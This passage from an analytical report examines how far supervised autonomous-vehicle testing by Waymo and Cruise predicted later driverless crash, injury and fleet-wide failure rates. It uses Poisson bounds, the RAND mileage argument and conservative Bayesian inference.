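Whether an airbag deployed is less open to dispute than what counts as a crash. The supervised cars had two real and five simulated events in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle. The real events alone give a rate of 0.33 per million miles (interval 0.04 to 1.2), and including the simulated ones raises it to 1.15 (interval 0.5 to 2.4). Waymo's latest figure for driverless service, which also counts airbags in any vehicle, is 0.29 per million miles over 271.3 million miles.

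Here the forecast was about four times too high, while the rate from the crash log was almost exactly right. The crash log's accuracy is surely a coincidence, because its rate is based on only two events and leaves out five collisions that safety drivers prevented. The definitions also differ, since the simulated airbag deployments depend on an assumed threshold for the change in speed. If only three of the five simulated crashes would have triggered an airbag, the forecast drops to 0.8, which is still nearly three times the later rate.

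The first million driverless miles can't settle the question. Victor and colleagues reported two collisions serious enough for a federal crash-sampling program, which covers police-reported crashes in which at least one vehicle is towed. That threshold is similar to airbag deployment but not the same, and two events in a million miles are compatible with any rate from 0.2 to 7 per million miles.

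Intersection injuries show the same pattern as the airbag data. Schwall and colleagues graded 11 of the 15 angled events S1, which means each had at least a 10% chance of causing an injury. The 2019 software on its own should therefore have had at least 0.18 injury crashes of this kind per million miles. Waymo's latest data release lists 15 intersection injury crashes, or 0.06 per million miles. The improvement was already visible in an earlier release, which listed 10 such crashes where human drivers would have had 262.

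A forecast like this one tends to become less accurate when engineers act on it. Waymo adds each takeover to a library of scenarios for testing later software, so engineers try to eliminate any collision that appears in a replay. If they succeed, the forecast looks too pessimistic in hindsight, even though it helped prevent those collisions. Curbside scrapes that never appeared in the replays wouldn't get the same attention. That would explain why the forecast was too high for collisions seen in replays and too low for curbside scrapes, though the published data can't confirm it.

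### What zero severe events can show

None of the 46 supervised events reached S2 or S3, the two most severe classes. The upper limit of about $3/n$ on their rate follows from the chance of seeing none in $n$ miles, which is $e^{-\lambda n}$ at a steady rate of $\lambda$ per mile. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing none is

$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

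With no severe crashes in 6.1 million miles, the 95% upper limit on the rate is 0.49 per million miles, or about one every 2 million miles. Serious injuries don't correspond exactly to severity classes S2 and S3, but a fleet that matched the human rate of about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles would have had a 28% chance of driving that far without one. This result is therefore compatible with a car much safer than human drivers or one twice as dangerous.

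This bound also relies on the simulator, because the count of zero includes simulated outcomes as well as real ones. The log would be enough, without simulation, for a crash that nobody could avert.

Schwall and colleagues suggest that analysts may still be able to learn about severe risk from light contacts by considering the geometry of each one. In their figures for human drivers on urban roads, rear-end collisions make up 34% of police-reported crashes but 5% of fatal ones, while angled collisions make up 27% of police-reported crashes and 24% of fatal ones. An angled collision is therefore about six times as likely to be fatal as a rear-end one. The supervised crash log consisted mostly of rear-end contacts, but the replays gave a more worrying picture.

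But the method gives no information about types of crash that never occurred. Cars striking pedestrians or cyclists account for 2% of crashes in the same human data but 33% of fatal ones. Waymo had no such event in 2019, real or simulated, so it had nothing to extrapolate from.

### The mileage argument

Deaths are rarer still. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a study from the research organization RAND, asked how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they are safe. If $R$ is the chance of getting through one mile without a failure and $C$ the desired level of confidence, the required number of failure-free miles is

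$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}$$

Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At 50% confidence, which carmakers sometimes accept for individual components, 64 million miles without a death would be enough.

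That is the easy case, because it assumes that nobody dies. To measure a death rate near that of human drivers with a 20% margin of error, the same hundred cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years and involve about 96 deaths. The safer the cars are, the longer this takes. RAND repeated the argument in testimony using the slightly higher death rate of 2015, which lowers the failure-free requirement only to about 267 million miles.

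By contrast, at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same formula requires just under 4 million injury-free miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that driving a few million miles could demonstrate acceptable injury and crash rates, at least if the car performs perfectly. Consistent with this, Kusano and colleagues could later distinguish Waymo's injury-crash rate from the human rate after 7.1 million driverless miles.

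With a safety driver on board, the requirement becomes much stricter. The formula needs a record of every death that the software would have caused, and the safety driver removes most of them. If all of those deaths are avertable and the driver averts a share $s$, then $n$ supervised miles without a death show only that

$$f < \frac{3}{n(1-s)}$$

If safety drivers prevent 90% of crashes ($s$ = 90%), a company would need 2.75 billion supervised miles to reach the conclusion that 275 million driverless miles would support. Kalra and Paddock note that developers can analyze a takeover afterwards to determine whether it prevented a crash. If that analysis were perfect, each supervised mile would be as informative as a driverless one, but it probably isn't perfect for the rare and strange crashes that kill people.

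Waymo's driverless fleet has since covered nearly 275 million miles, far faster than a hundred test cars could have. But it was carrying the public, and Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company could know before doing that. They concluded that developers cannot show their cars are safe through test driving alone and need other methods as well. They also wanted regulations that can change as evidence comes in, because some uncertainty will remain whatever the method.

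### Counting what was known before the test

The mileage formula leaves out anything a company knew before its cars went on the road. Zhao and colleagues propose conservative Bayesian inference as an alternative. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, an assessor first assigns a probability to every possible death rate, then updates these probabilities with the test results. But nobody really holds such detailed beliefs. Choosing a convenient curve to represent them adds assumptions, and a test with no deaths provides too little data to correct those assumptions.

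Zhao and colleagues ask for much less. The assessor states only a confidence $\theta$ that the car meets some engineering goal, a death rate of at most $\epsilon$. Many detailed sets of beliefs are compatible with that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favorable conclusion. When there have been no deaths, the worst case is that the car either just meets the goal or just misses the limit $p$ that the company wants to claim. For rates this small, the number of miles needed to reach a confidence of $c$ simplifies to

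$$n = \frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}$$

Suppose $p$ is the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, $\epsilon$ is one hundredth of that, and $c$ is 95%. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that the car's death rate is at most $\epsilon$ needs 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who starts at 50% needs 273 million, almost the same as in the mileage argument, and one who starts at 10% needs 476 million. At 95%, no road test is needed.

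That last case shows how much depends on $\theta$. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the track record of similar systems, on simulation, and especially on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. This is reasonable, but in the Cruise crash, a collision detection subsystem designed to reduce risk after a crash set the car moving with a person underneath. That is a reason not to set $\theta$ high on such grounds.

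The method also requires many more miles after a death. To claim a rate below 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles after one death, a company with 90% prior confidence would need 3.9 billion miles. A Bayesian analysis that starts with all rates equally likely would require 1.15 billion. Zhao and colleagues consider this caution to be in the public interest.

For Waymo's 2019 data, the same reasoning gives a modest gain in confidence. Suppose an assessor was 50% sure that the software's rate of severe crashes was at most a tenth of the human rate of 0.21 per million miles. After 6.1 million miles without a severe crash, the assessor could be 76% sure that the software's rate was below the human one. An assessor who started at 90% could be 97% sure. Supervised driving therefore can't replace other good evidence in a safety case, but it can add support to that evidence, provided that the replays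 would have detected the severe crashes that drivers prevented.

### The odds of meeting the Cruise fault

The Cruise dragging allows a similar calculation for a single known fault. In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Chen and Shladover counted 9.2 million supervised miles in San Francisco. The chance of at least one such collision over that distance would be

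$$1-e^{-9.2/10} \approx 60\%$$

at the high end of Cruise's range and

$$1-e^{-9.2/100} \approx 9\%$$

at the low end. These are overestimates for Cruise, because the 9.2 million miles belong to four companies and only one of them had the fault. Over five million miles, roughly what Cruise had driven altogether, the chances are 39% and 5%.

Cruise could easily have tested for years without encountering the situation. The company would have had to drive between 30 million and 300 million miles to be 95% sure of encountering it at least once.

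Encountering this situation in supervised testing would not have been enough to reveal the failure, because a safety driver has two chances to intervene. The driver might brake before the car hits the pedestrian, and if not, would almost certainly stop it from pulling away afterwards. If, for illustration, the driver prevents half of the first collisions and cuts short 95% of the second movements, only one in 40 of these events would run its full course. The chance of recording a full event in 9.2 million miles would then fall from 60% to about 2% at the high end of the range, and from 9% to 0.2% at the low end.

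However long supervised testing went on, it would not show what the car would do on its own after a person ended up on the ground in front of it, because the safety driver would keep the car still. After a thousand encounters, the log would show many near misses and some minor collisions, from which engineers could learn how often people end up in that position. Still, Cruise produced its estimate in three weeks from simulations and records of past driving, which presumably included supervised trips. The data could therefore support a forecast of this fault once somebody knew what to look for.

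### Failure by failure

Miles are the wrong unit for measuring exposure to failures that affect a whole fleet. Waymo's supervised cars drove their 6.1 million miles in one year, in one metropolitan area. If a blackout affects every car in a city at once, those miles amount to a single year of observation. A year without a blackout is consistent, at 95% confidence, with an average of up to three a year. A larger test fleet wouldn't narrow that range, but testing in several cities or using city records of past blackouts would.

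The last table shows how far supervised data could have predicted each kind of failure. The ratings are judgments, and those for long stops and fleet-wide failures are based on the least evidence, because companies haven't published their records of stops during supervised testing.

| Kind of failure | Could supervised data predict it? | Added analysis needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent minor contact | Roughly, but not contacts that come with serving passengers | Separate estimates for parking and waiting at curbs | Forecast of 7.5 per million miles; Victor and colleagues counted 20, or 12 without parking |
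| Averted collisions | Yes, for the software tested | What-if simulation of every takeover, with fixed objects and varied human reactions | 27 prevented contacts in Schwall and colleagues; later airbag crashes were about a quarter of the forecast |
| Rare severe crashes | Only an upper limit on the rate | Staged emergencies and simulation, combined with road miles by a method such as that of Zhao and colleagues | No S2 or S3 events in 6.1 million miles still allows one per 2 million |
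| Post-collision actions | Hardly at all | Hazard analysis, false impact signals, and a record of what the car planned to do after a takeover | Cruise's pullover fault, which a safety driver would have interrupted |
| Long stops | How often and where, but not how long | Counts of every stop and request for help, a queueing model, and retrieval drills | A stopped Waymo car delayed a San Francisco ambulance by 40 minutes |
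| Fleet-wide failures | Some causes, but not the scale | Tests in which many cars lose signals, network or power at once | Waymo's 1,593 stops in the December 2025 blackout, after its procedure had worked in smaller ones |
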